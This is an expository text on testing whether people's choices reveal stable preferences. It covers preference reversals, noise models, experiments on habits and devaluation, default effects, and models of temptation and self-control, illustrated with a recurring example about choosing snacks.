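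Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the chooser's own standards. The transitivity row fits that conclusion, though it covers only 41 violations. The 37% of conflicts that people left unresolved are harder to interpret. The researchers suspect that some participants got tired. People did leave more conflicts unresolved at their last opportunity than at their first, but the difference could be due to chance.

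Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. For only two of the six axioms did people revise their choices to fit the axiom clearly more often than to fit its opposite. These were transitivity and the rule that an option chosen from three should still be chosen when one of the other two is removed. A new online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second axiom, though the effect was smaller. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated axioms even when somebody points them out. The data for some axioms were also sparse, with only seven violations of one of the opposite rules reaching the revision stage.

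A third experiment suggests the opposite. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, thought the original design had made the axioms look too good because it set them beside absurd opposites and gave no hint why anyone might reject them. They dropped the opposites and showed most participants lotteries in a form that made clear what each option would pay in the same event. They also let all participants, including those who had never accepted the axiom, revise any of their responses.

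The researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that clearly fit one definition were intentional. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for transitivity too. The exception was the rule against taking a lottery with worse chances of the same prizes, where the two were about equally common.

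The two experiments partly test different things. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied only people who had accepted a rule, and looked at what they did when they learned they had broken it. Herweg and colleagues included people who had never wanted the rule, so they were bound to find more violations that people stood by. Both experiments also used lotteries chosen to produce violations, so neither shows how often people's ordinary choices conflict. If Mara's colleague finds a circle in her choices, it makes sense to show it to her. She may decide that one choice was silly and change it, or she may have a reason the colleague hadn't thought of.

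### Preference reversals

All the tests so far compare choices with other choices. An observer can also ask someone to put a price on each option, then check whether they choose the one they priced higher. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people very often choose the option they priced lower.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets like this one:

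| | Chance of winning | Prize | Chance of losing | Loss | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 99% | $4 | 1% | $1 | $3.95 |
| $ bet | 33% | $16 | 67% | $2 | $3.94 |

Each pair of bets has a P bet, which is nearly certain to pay a little, and a $ bet, which might pay a lot. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

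The students chose the P bet 51% of the time but gave it the higher price only 12% of the time. After choosing the P bet, they later asked more for the $ bet in 83% of cases. After choosing the $ bet, they asked more for the P bet in only 6% of cases. Of the 173 students, 127 asked more for the $ bet every time they had chosen the P bet.

The students do not seem to have been indifferent. They rated the strength of their preference at each choice, and 65% of them never used the lowest rating, "slight". Their ratings were as high when they reversed their preference as when they didn't.

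The researchers had predicted the pattern from earlier work, in which people's choices had depended more on the odds and their prices more on the amounts of money. They proposed that someone naming a price starts from the amount to be won and adjusts it down for the odds and the possible loss, but not far enough, while someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets and buying prices instead of selling prices, gave this explanation some support. The larger the $ bet's prize was relative to the P bet's, the more people priced the $ bet higher, but this ratio had almost no connection with which bet they chose. The sizes of the losses affected choices but not prices.

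Reversals were less common with buying prices, which people set much lower than selling prices. They persisted in a third experiment, a careful test with real money. In it, 14 students made every choice and named every price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. A roulette wheel then set an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, he sold the bet for that amount. Otherwise he played it, so he had nothing to gain by exaggerating. After choosing the P bet, these students still asked more for the $ bet 56% of the time, while the opposite reversal occurred 11% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, later found reversals among the customers of a Las Vegas casino.

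Economists had good reason to worry, because if the way a question is asked decides which option comes out ahead, there may be no ranking for a utility function to represent. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) set out to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. They considered explanations that would have left economic theory intact, such as that people weren't trying because no money was at stake, or that they were asking a high price out of a habit of bargaining. The reversals persisted in experiments that removed these causes. According to Collins and James (2015), James Cox and David Grether made reversals less common in 1996.

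Many psychologists concluded from this research that people often don't have a preference between two bets until somebody asks. They construct one while answering, and different questions lead them to different preferences. Other researchers conclude, more cautiously, that people do have preferences but that choices, prices or both measure them badly.

### Reversals and noise

Both conclusions assume that people with stable preferences would give matching answers. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that their answers may not match if choices and prices are noisy to different degrees.

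Suppose someone values a lottery exactly as much as a sure $12. Each time the person chooses or states a value, that figure shifts up or down by a random amount, with a standard deviation of $4 in choices and $2 in stated values. If the alternative is a sure $10, the person should prefer the lottery. The chance of taking the $10 anyway is Φ(−2/4), or 31%, and the chance of stating a value below $10 is Φ(−2/2), or 16%. The person looks more cautious when choosing, although the underlying preference is the same. If the sure amount is $14, the chances are 69% and 84%, and the person looks more cautious when stating values.

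So equal percentages are the wrong thing to look for unless the noise is the same in both tasks. Under weaker assumptions, stable preferences allow a whole range of results:

- If the noise is symmetric for each person, the two percentages for a group can differ by up to 50 points.
- If, in addition, the noise is unrelated to people's preferences, and preferences themselves are spread symmetrically around the average, both percentages must be on the same side of 50%.

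O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these tests to 323 earlier experiments, nearly all of them on preference reversals, and to 424 more from two recent studies in which the same people made choices and stated values. In more than 70% of the experiments in each set, people looked more cautious when choosing, as earlier researchers had found. This is how often the data ruled out stable preferences under each set of assumptions:

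| Assumptions about people | 323 earlier experiments | 424 recent experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Same noise in choices and values | 67% | 55% |
| Symmetric noise | 3% | 0% |
| Symmetric noise, unrelated to preferences | 9% | 0.5% |
| The same, with symmetric preferences | 20% | 12% |

Even in the last row, 80 to 90% of the experiments are compatible with stable preferences.

The recent studies allow a more thorough test because they record each person's stated value for the lottery and offer several certain amounts as alternatives to it. The researchers sorted these experiments into 84 groups, with an average of 815 people in each. They assumed that preferences and noise follow bell curves, and estimated the average value of the lottery once from choices and once from stated values. The two averages differed by more than chance could explain in 77% of the groups by one method of estimation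 and 82% by another.

The same data can pass one test and fail the other because the first test is so easy to pass. Suppose the average person really does treat a lottery as worth $9 when choosing and $12 when stating a value. With the same noise as before, and everyone alike, the results for three certain amounts would be:

| Certain amount | Choose the certain amount | State a lower value for the lottery |
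|---|---|---|
| $6 | 23% | 0.1% |
| $11 | 69% | 31% |
| $14 | 89% | 84% |

At $6 both figures are below 50%, and at $14 both are above it, so neither experiment would be evidence against stable preferences. An experimenter who tested a single offer would get figures on opposite sides of 50% only if that offer happened to be between $9 and $12. Someone who looks at all the offers together can estimate that choices switch at $9 and compare this with the average stated value of $12.

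Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment shows how easy the easier test is to pass. Students chose the P bet 51% of the time but priced it higher in only 12% of comparisons, and 51% is too close to half for the test to treat it as a preference for either bet. Noise alone could explain those figures only if most students really preferred the $ bet and chose almost at random, which is hard to reconcile with the strong preferences they reported.

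The harder test checks stable preferences and the assumptions about noise together, so a rejection could mean that either or both are wrong. Some of those assumptions are doubtful. The stated values did not follow a bell curve, since their median was $2.77 above their average. Some of the rejections may be due to this skew rather than to unstable preferences.

Choices looked more cautious than stated values in about half of the groupings and less cautious in the other half. The direction depended partly on the type of question. People tended to be more cautious in choosing when the options were a certain amount and a lottery with two possible outcomes, and more cautious in stating values when the lottery had three. There was no clear tendency when both options were lotteries with two outcomes. So if preferences did shift between the two tasks, they didn't follow the general rule suggested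 by earlier research, that people construct cautious preferences when choosing and bold ones when naming prices.

O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend asking the same people both kinds of question. Mara's colleague could ask her on some mornings which snack she wants, and on others what she would pay for each. If she picks the doughnut on Monday and offers more for the apple on Tuesday, noise could easily be the reason. But if over many mornings she usually picks the doughnut and also usually offers more for the apple, symmetric noise around a single ranking can't fully explain this.

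## Testing for habit

If Mara takes a doughnut every morning without thinking about it, her choices will pass every consistency test, even though she may have stopped liking doughnuts months ago. An observer can find out whether her choices still depend on what she wants only by changing what she wants and seeing whether her choices change too.

An action is *goal-directed* if someone does it to get its result. The person must want the result and believe the action will bring it, so the action should stop if they lose either the desire or the belief. A *habit* is an action that a familiar situation triggers, whatever the person now thinks of its result. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) review evidence that a place, a time of day or the previous step in a routine can trigger a habit without first bringing any goal to mind. For example, Mara might reach for a doughnut because it is ten o'clock and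 she has just filled her coffee cup.

### How a habit outlasts the wish for its reward

The psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect is an early and still influential explanation of habits. Bouton (2021) explains in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that a reward strengthens the link between a situation and the act someone has just performed in it, so the person tends to repeat the act when the situation recurs. The link contains no information about the reward, so it stays the same when the person stops wanting the reward.

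Suppose the link has a strength between 0 and 1, and each doughnut Mara enjoys at the counter closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1. The strength after n doughnuts is then

1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 0.41 after five doughnuts and 0.88 after twenty. If Mara goes off doughnuts while she is on holiday, the strength is still 0.88 when she comes back, because nothing has happened at the counter to change it. It begins to fall only when she takes a doughnut there and doesn't enjoy it. If each disappointment removes a tenth of the strength, it takes six of them to bring it below 0.5. If she had been choosing doughnuts for their taste, she would have stopped on the first day.

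### The devaluation test

A *devaluation test* makes an outcome less wanted and then checks whether the action that used to produce it continues. With rats, it usually goes like this:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, researchers put the rat off the pellets. They may let it eat until it is full, or inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it sick, after it has eaten some. Rats in a comparison group get the same pellets and injections on separate days, so they don't connect the two.
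3. The researchers return the rat to the lever and count how often it presses. This time no pellets come out.

If the rat presses less than the comparison group, it was pressing for the pellets. If it presses just as much, the researchers call the pressing a habit, since the rat would refuse a pellet if offered one.

The researchers withhold the pellets in the last step because the rat could otherwise learn from them. Even a rat that had been pressing the lever out of habit would taste something it now dislikes and gradually stop. Without pellets, the rat can press less than the comparison group only by combining two things it already knows, that the lever produces pellets and that the pellets are now disgusting. Any rat will eventually slow down if it gets nothing for pressing, which is another reason to have a comparison group.

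*Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes the first experiments. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one food while a different food arrived whether they pressed or not. They then gave some of the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and others an aversion to the free food. The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed significantly less than the others. Both groups had an aversion to one of the foods, so a general loss of appetite couldn't explain the difference.

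In 1982, Adams trained some rats for 100 rewarded presses and others for 500. After 100, rats that had been made averse to the food pressed less than rats that still liked it. After 500, the averse rats pressed as much as the others. Pressing was goal-directed at first and became a habit with practice.

Practice doesn't always have this effect. Rats that can choose between two actions with different rewards stay sensitive to the rewards' value even after long training. Klossek and colleagues found something similar in 42 children aged three and four, who touched pictures of butterflies on a screen to play clips from two cartoons. Half the children always saw both butterflies and could choose between them, while the others saw one at a time. The researchers then showed all the children the clips from one cartoon five times to bore them with it. In a test without clips, the children who had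 been able to choose favoured the butterfly for the other cartoon, but the rest showed no such preference. Twenty or so clips is very little practice for forming a habit, so some children in the second group may have lost track of which butterfly played which cartoon.

Habit formation also depends on how predictable the reward is. In Bouton's laboratory, rats could earn pellets by pressing a lever during a 30-second tone, but only half of the tones brought a reward. After more than 1,000 rewarded presses, these rats were still pressing for the pellets rather than out of habit, although about 360 can be enough to create a habit when the lever works all the time. When every tone brought a reward, the rats did form a habit. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once they can count on the result. If this applies to people, a box of doughnuts that is always there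 at ten o'clock is a good way to create a habit. An apple next to it makes a habit less likely, because Mara has a choice between two different rewards.

### Stale popcorn

In *The pull of the past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) tested a habit people had formed in everyday life. They gave popcorn to 98 people at a campus cinema, who thought they were in a study of taste in films. Some of the popcorn was an hour old and some was seven days old. The participants watched trailers for 15 minutes, and the researchers weighed the boxes before and after. Participants also reported how much they liked the popcorn and how often they ate it at the cinema.

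Another 60 people ate the same popcorn in a meeting room while they watched music videos. In a second experiment, 89 people at the cinema held a box with a handle that kept one hand occupied, so that some had to eat with the hand they normally used and others with the opposite one. The table shows how much less of the box people ate when the popcorn was stale, in percentage points:

| | Weak popcorn habit | Strong popcorn habit |
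|---|---|---|
| Cinema | 30 less | 10 less (could be chance) |
| Meeting room | 11 less | 23 less |
| Cinema, usual hand | 12 less | 9 more (could be chance) |
| Cinema, other hand | no difference | 13 less |

People with strong habits disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else, but in the first experiment they ate about 63% of the box at the cinema whether it was fresh or stale. In the meeting room, they ate about half as much stale popcorn as fresh. Having to use the hand they didn't usually eat with also seemed to make them eat according to taste. Neal and colleagues think that the meeting room didn't trigger the habit, and that using the unfamiliar hand stopped people from carrying it out automatically.

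The result for the other hand is the weaker of the two, because it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also recruited the people in the meeting room separately, through flyers, so they may have differed from the cinema audience in other ways. People didn't much like even the fresh popcorn, rating it about 4 out of 7. But in one respect this test was harder to pass than the one with rats, because people with strong habits kept eating the stale popcorn even though they could taste it the whole time.

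An observer could not have discovered this by asking. When the researchers asked 22 other people why they ate popcorn at the cinema, 17 said it tasted good.

### Failed attempts to create habits

If long practice turns actions into habits, researchers should be able to create habits in people as Adams did in rats. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to have done so. Participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, for either one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they were full. Afterwards, participants who had practised for one day pressed less for that snack, but those who had practised for three days kept pressing as before.

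de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts to produce the same effect, including two that repeated Tricomi's experiment. In one of the others, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant electric shocks to their wrists. They practised either twice or 33 times with each warning signal. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. Students who kept pressing the pedal for that wrist would have been acting out of habit, but longer practice did not make this more common. It had no such effect in the other four experiments either.

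Two more teams later failed to repeat Tricomi's result. Most of their participants hardly changed their behaviour after eating their fill, however long they had practised. Both teams concluded that a single day of practice had been enough to create a habit, so more practice could add nothing.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these participants still wanted the snack. They would not have to eat what they earned right away, so someone who was full might reasonably have kept collecting food for later. Their own experiment therefore used money. The 107 students earned gold bars and diamonds of equal value, then learned that one of the two would now cost them money. About two-thirds clearly adjusted their behaviour. A larger share did so after three days of practice (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55), the opposite of what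 one would expect if practice had created a habit.

Students who rated the devalued prize as more pleasant also tended to adjust less. The rank correlation between how well the devaluation had worked and how much behaviour changed was 0.32, and the researchers found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 when they reanalysed the two earlier teams' data. These correlations are modest, so failed devaluation probably doesn't account for everyone who kept pressing. But they show that an observer should check whether each person has stopped wanting the outcome before calling the action a habit.

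In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) changed what the action did instead of how much people wanted the result. During training, pressing a key earned a reward 60% of the time and not pressing earned nothing. Later, not pressing earned a reward 90% of the time, so each press lowered the chance of a reward by 30 percentage points. In the first of three experiments, 50 students had practised four times as much with one shape on the screen as with another. They cut back equally for both, from pressing at about 90% of opportunities to fewer than 40%. The researchers also found no effect of extra practice in the other two experiments.

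Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found no connection between stress and habit-like behaviour, which some researchers had thought stress might bring out. *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* (2025) also reports that acute stress did not make people act more out of habit.

### Habits under time pressure

People may form habits in these experiments but override them before they act. *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (Hardwick et al., 2019) tested this by giving people too little time to override a habit. Over four days, 22 participants completed 4,000 trials in which they pressed one of four keys for each of four unfamiliar symbols. The researchers then swapped the keys for two of the symbols. By one measure the participants had no habit, since they needed about 44 trials to learn the new arrangement, hardly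 more than the 40 they needed when they had barely practised the old one.

Participants then had to press a key exactly on the last of four tones, while the symbol appeared anywhere from 0 to 1.2 seconds before that tone. With less than about 0.3 seconds to prepare, they could only guess. With 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, they often pressed the key that had been correct before the swap. With more time, they usually pressed the new one. People who had barely practised the old arrangement did not show this tendency to press the old key.

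Hardwick and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that the habitual response is ready first and the intended one replaces it slightly later, so the habit shows only if the person has to act in between. Someone with plenty of time can therefore have a strong habit that never affects what they do.

Pursuing something one no longer wants goes a step further than pressing an outdated key. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, tested both after six days of identical training. In one experiment, 28 people had to learn new responses, and time pressure brought back the old ones, as Hardwick and colleagues had found. In the other, 29 people learned that one of two rewards had lost its value and that they should stop responding for it. They held back about 83% of the time even with only 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, and they did not respond for the unwanted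 reward more often when rushed. Time pressure made people respond less in general. After allowing for this, Rafei and colleagues found slightly more habit-like behaviour at the shortest times, but the effect was far smaller than in the first experiment.

A few days of practice can give people a habit of movement, but there is little evidence that it makes them pursue things they don't want. Popcorn eaters have usually practised for much longer. Rafei and colleagues mention another experiment in which people struggled to hold back a practised response, but only when it used associations they had learned long before, such as A with 1 and B with 2. Mara's colleague should give more weight to the possibility of habit if Mara has been going to the same counter for years than if she started last week.

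### Pensions and health plans

People make some of their most expensive repeated choices by doing almost nothing. In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published a study of a large American company that had started enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Employees could leave the plan or change its terms at any time. Of those hired under the new system, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired the year before, who had to sign up themselves. By default, the company put 3% of each participant's pay into a low-risk money market fund. About 60% of the new participants kept both that rate and that fund, a combination only about 1% of the earlier participants had chosen.

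Benjamin Handel, who also worked on the TikTok study, published similar evidence on health insurance in 2013. A large firm introduced new plans and made all its employees choose one. In later years, employees who did nothing stayed in the same plan. Prices then changed so much that, for some employees, one plan became worse than another however much medical care they needed. Only 11% of the employees in that plan left it in the first year, and about a quarter had left by the second. Handel estimated that the average employee would give up about $2,000 a year rather than switch.

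These choices are hard to explain as revealed preferences, because that would mean new employees suddenly began to prefer money market funds and many people prefer to pay more for worse insurance. Habit in the psychologists' sense doesn't explain them well either, since staying in a plan isn't an act that anyone has practised. There are at least two other explanations.

One possible reason people stay put is a *switching cost*, such as the time and paperwork it takes to change. A person who compares the plans will change only if the gain is bigger than this cost. Another reason is inattention. A person who never looks at the alternatives can't prefer one of them, however good it is. Suppose 11% of employees review their plan each year, and all of them leave once they see that it is the worse one. Then 11% will have left after one year and 1 − 0.89², or 21%, after two. If switching costs were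 the whole explanation, and neither costs nor prices changed, everyone who was going to leave would do so in the first year. Handel's figures look more like inattention, although costs and prices do change. His $2,000 figure measures how strongly people stay put but doesn't identify the reason.

Habit, switching costs, inattention and real liking can all make someone choose the same thing year after year. An observer can often separate them by seeing what happens when circumstances change:

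| Why the person repeats the choice | Everyone has to choose afresh | The person moves, with the same options | A better product appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | May change, if the new procedure breaks the routine | Often changes | Carries on while the situation looks the same |
| Switching cost | Changes, if staying is now as much trouble as leaving | Carries on, if changing is still as much trouble | Changes if the gain is bigger than the cost |
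| Inattention | Changes, if choosing means looking at the options | Changes only if the move prompts a review | Carries on until somebody points it out |
| Real liking | Makes the same choice | Makes the same choice | Changes if the new product suits them better |

Making people choose again is a good way to find out whether they really like their current option, because the other three explanations predict that people will often switch. Handel made a similar comparison without forcing anyone to choose again. New employees, who had no old plan to stay in, chose differently from similar employees who had joined earlier. If the earlier employees had stayed because they liked their plans, the two groups should have made similar choices.

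Moving is a better test for habit than a new product is. Neal and colleagues cite studies in which people kept up their habits, largely regardless of their goals, while they lived in the same surroundings. After moving somewhere without the old cues, they seemed able to act on their intentions. A new product is most useful for telling switching costs from inattention, particularly if the observer can tell some people about it and not others. If people switch just because they were told, inattention was probably what had kept them from switching.

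People often have mixed reasons for a choice. Someone may keep a plan partly because they like it and partly because they dread the forms. Madrian and Shea also thought that some employees took the company's default as advice, much as a star on the broccoli can show a child what the parents want. Those employees had paid attention, but they followed the default because they trusted their employer.

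### Mara on a full stomach

Mara's colleague can run a devaluation test with a box of doughnuts. One morning, well before ten o'clock, the colleague brings the box to Mara's desk and invites her to eat as many as she likes. When she has had enough, the colleague offers her one more to check that she doesn't want it. At ten, Mara goes to the counter as usual, where the doughnuts and apples are in closed boxes. The colleague notes which box she reaches for and stops her before she eats anything.

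If she leaves the doughnuts alone, her usual choice probably depends on wanting one. But she might just be full, so on another morning the colleague should fill her up with something else, such as toast. If she takes a doughnut after toast but not after doughnuts, her choice depends on her appetite for doughnuts in particular.

If she reaches for a doughnut anyway, habit becomes more likely, but how much more depends on how well the devaluation worked. Suppose the colleague starts out 20% confident that she acts out of habit. Someone with the habit would reach for a doughnut 90% of the time even when full of them, and someone who chooses for taste would do so 10% of the time. Seeing her reach for one then raises the probability of habit to

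(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that, if she isn't acting out of habit, she still wants a doughnut, perhaps to take home. In that case she would reach for one 90% of the time. The chance of her reaching for one without a habit then rises from 10% to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 34%, and the probability of habit rises only to 40%. The colleague could reduce this problem by telling her that she has to eat whatever she takes right away.

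The popcorn study suggests two more checks, neither of which requires Mara to overeat. The colleague could put the same snacks in a meeting room on another floor, or ask her to carry something in the hand she normally reaches with. If she starts taking apples, she probably took some of her doughnuts because of the counter and the familiar movement. If she still takes doughnuts, she probably likes them.

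A clear habit shows that Mara would take a doughnut whether or not she wanted it. It doesn't show that she dislikes doughnuts, and she may well want one on most days. If rewards built her habit of taking a doughnut at the counter, she probably enjoyed them when she started.

### Habits that people form on purpose

Suppose Mara decided a year ago to eat more fruit. She deliberately took an apple every time she went to the counter, and now she does it without thinking. In a devaluation test, she might reach for an apple even when she was sick of them, and a psychologist would then call her action a habit. But the action still seems connected to what she values, since she formed the habit because she cared about her health.

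People often use habits in this way. Kool and colleagues (2018) give the example of someone who gets into the habit of checking traffic reports before leaving work, which helps them plan the best route home. Aristotle went further and argued that people become just or brave by repeatedly doing just or brave things. If he is right, someone who returns a lost wallet without having to think about it may be more honest than someone who has to weigh the reasons first.

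Even a habit someone formed on purpose can outlast its purpose. Mara may have stopped caring about her health in the spring and still be taking apples in the autumn. Her apple this morning would then be evidence of what she valued last year. To find out whether she still values her health, the colleague needs to look at how she treats the habit. If she does, she should start again after a holiday interrupts the routine, and give up the apples if her doctor says they are bad for her. She will probably have to think about both decisions, so they are better evidence of her values than another apple at ten o'clock.

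## Separating the desires behind one choice

Suppose the colleague has ruled out habit, and Mara takes the doughnut because she wants it. She may also have wanted the apple, for her health, so the colleague has to infer the separate desires behind her overall preference.

### Putting bounds on the weights

The simplest method is to treat each option's utility as a sum. The colleague scores the snacks on taste and on health, then multiplies each score by a weight that represents how much Mara cares about that feature. Suppose the doughnut is 3 points better than the apple on taste and 2 points worse on health. If Mara takes it, then

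3 × (weight on taste) > 2 × (weight on health).

Her choice shows only that her weight on taste is more than two-thirds of her weight on health. She may care more about a point of health than about a point of taste and still take this doughnut, because its advantage in taste is larger than its disadvantage in health.

The next day's doughnuts are plain, only 1 point better than the apple on taste and still 2 points worse on health. If Mara turns one down, her weight on taste is less than twice her weight on health. Together, the two choices put the ratio of her taste weight to her health weight between 2/3 and 2. A doughnut that was 2 points better on taste and 2 points worse on health would show whether the ratio is above or below 1. Offering the first doughnut again would repeat the same trade-off, so it could show how noisy her choices are but would not otherwise narrow the range.

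Even an exact ratio would leave out how strong the two desires are. A strong desire can lose to a slightly stronger one and leave no trace in the choice:

| | Pull of the doughnut's taste | Pull of the apple's healthiness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara is torn | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| Mara hardly cares | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Mara cares only about taste | 30 | 0 | 30 |

She takes the doughnut in every row. We might identify the last row from her response times, since the difference there is much larger, but we would not be able to tell the first two apart.

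The colleague can learn more by changing one feature at a time and asking how much Mara would pay for the change. Suppose one unit of utility is worth 10 cents to her. If she is torn, with a weight of 10 on taste, she would pay up to $1 for a doughnut one point tastier and no less healthy. If she hardly cares, with a weight of 1, she would pay up to 10 cents. Although she chose the doughnut, the colleague can find her weight on health the same way, by asking how much she would pay for a healthier apple that tasted the same.

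Economists sometimes try to separate the desires behind ordinary purchases. In *Revealed Preference Analysis of Characteristics Models*, Blow, Browning and Crawford (2008) worked out when shoppers' purchases are consistent with caring about the characteristics of products rather than the products themselves. They also showed how to learn something about what those characteristics are worth to each shopper. For example, a choice between two cartons of milk that differ only in fat content gives some evidence of how much a shopper cares about fat.

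Any such calculation depends on which features the colleague includes. If Mara also likes to eat what her friends are eating, and the colleague leaves that out, he or she will overestimate the weight Mara puts on taste whenever her friends are eating doughnuts. Her desires also may not simply add up. She might not think about health at all until her third doughnut of the week, and then no fixed pair of weights will fit her choices on both Monday and Friday.

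### Choosing what will be on the counter

Another way to detect a losing desire is to offer Mara a *menu choice*, a choice about which options will be available later. On Monday the office manager asks her whether to put out apples, doughnuts or both on Tuesday. In the standard theory, a menu is worth as much as the best thing on it, so removing an option can never help. If Mara asks the manager to leave out the doughnuts, she apparently expects their presence to make her worse off.

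Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), in *Temptation*, describe someone struggling to control how many calories they eat. At the table, this person may choose just like someone who simply enjoys high-calorie meals. The two differ earlier, when the person who is struggling avoids menus that contain such meals.

People sometimes restrict their own options. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe an experiment by Marco Casari in which 65% of participants preferred $100 to a later $110 when the payments were near, but preferred the $110 when both were further away. Casari then let these people commit in advance to the larger payment. When committing was free, 61.5% did so, but only 17.9% did when it cost $2. In a field experiment in the Philippines, 28.8% of customers accepted a savings account that locked up their money until a date or target they had chosen, although it paid no more interest than an ordinary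 account.

The best-known model of such choices comes from Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*. They are the economists who want to test theories only against choices, and they accordingly define temptation by how people choose among menus. Each option has two utilities. The *commitment utility*, u, ranks the options as Mara would if she could settle the matter in advance, with only one thing on the counter. The *temptation utility*, v, measures how strongly each option pulls at her when it is there. Faced with a menu, she takes whatever has the highest u + v. Beforehand, she values the menu at

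(highest u + v on the menu) − (highest v on the menu).

The value of a menu to her is the commitment utility of the option she will take, minus the utility she loses by resisting temptation. That loss is the gap in temptation utility, v, between the most tempting option and the one she takes, so it is zero if she gives in.

Suppose the apple has u = 5 and v = 0, and the doughnut has u = 2 and v = 4. The totals are 5 and 6, so Mara takes the doughnut. The apple-only menu is worth 5 − 0 = 5 to her, and the full menu is worth 6 − 4 = 2. The table compares her with three other people:

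| | Apple (u, v) | Doughnut (u, v) | Value of apples only | Value of both | Value of doughnuts only | Takes from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 5, 0 | 2, 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | Doughnut |
| Unconflicted doughnut lover | 5, 0 | 6, 0 | 5 | 6 | 6 | Doughnut |
| Someone less tempted than Mara | 5, 0 | 2, 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Apple |
| Unconflicted apple lover | 5, 0 | 4, 0 | 5 | 5 | 4 | Apple |

Mara and the doughnut lover have the same totals of 5 and 6, so an observer at the counter could not tell them apart. But Mara would give up as much as 3 units of utility to have the doughnuts removed, whereas the doughnut lover would give up some utility to keep them. The two apple eaters also make the same choice, though only one of them would be glad to have the doughnuts removed.

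For the person who resists, adding doughnuts to the apples lowers the menu's value by 2, which equals the pull of the doughnut. For Mara, who gives in, it lowers the value by 3, and the drop would be the same whether the pull was 4 or 40. Comparing these menus therefore shows how strong a temptation is if the person resists it, but only its minimum strength if they give in.

In an older model by Robert Strotz, a person's later choices follow temptation alone, so they would restrict a menu only if they expected to give in. Under that model, the full menu in the table can be worth 5 or 2, but not 3. A value in between therefore indicates someone who expects to resist temptation but dislikes having to. The difference matters because, if resisting takes effort, a smoking ban could make life easier even for former smokers who would never have relapsed.

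### A story that people preferred not to be offered

Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, looked for such people among 120 participants at New York University, using gossip as the temptation. Each participant spent ten minutes writing down the strangest thing that had ever happened to them. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter opened the envelope containing it in front of everyone, read the story and looked surprised.

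Participants then learned about a dull task in which they would watch a four-digit number change every second for up to an hour. Five times, without warning, the computer would prompt them for the last number they had seen, and they would earn $2 for each correct answer. Anyone who read the story during the task would be paid for only four of the five answers. Participants left the room one at a time and didn't know who had read the story, so it would have been hard for them to hear it from someone else afterwards.

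Before the task, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access, or the freedom to decide during the task. Half the time, the computer gave them the freedom to decide, regardless of their rankings. Otherwise, it drew a menu at random, with better odds for menus they had ranked higher. This procedure gave participants a reason to rank the menus honestly and let Toussaert see what people did with a choice they had tried to avoid.

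| Ranking, from best to worst | Likely reason | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No story, free to decide, story | Tempted, but expects to resist | 36% |
| Free to decide, then the others | Wants to keep options open | 34% |
| No story tied with free to decide, then story | Not tempted | 9% |
| No story, story, free to decide | Would feel guilty about choosing to read | 7% |
| No story, then the other two tied | Tempted, and expects to give in | 2.5% |
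| Other rankings | | 12% |

If people had ranked the menus at random, about 8% would have given the ranking in the top row. Some people who gave that ranking may have had only a trivial preference, so Toussaert also asked how much money, from 1 to 50 cents, or how many extra minutes of the task participants would give to replace one menu with another. Of the 43 people in the top row, 25 would give something to lose the freedom to decide. Reclassifying everyone by these answers left 23% of participants with the self-control ranking.

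These people also predicted their own behaviour well. Toussaert offered participants $2 for correctly guessing what somebody with the same ranking would do if free to decide. Of the 43, 42 guessed that the other person would not read the story. The computer let 27 of them decide, and only one read it. Of the other 60 participants who were free to decide, 15 did.

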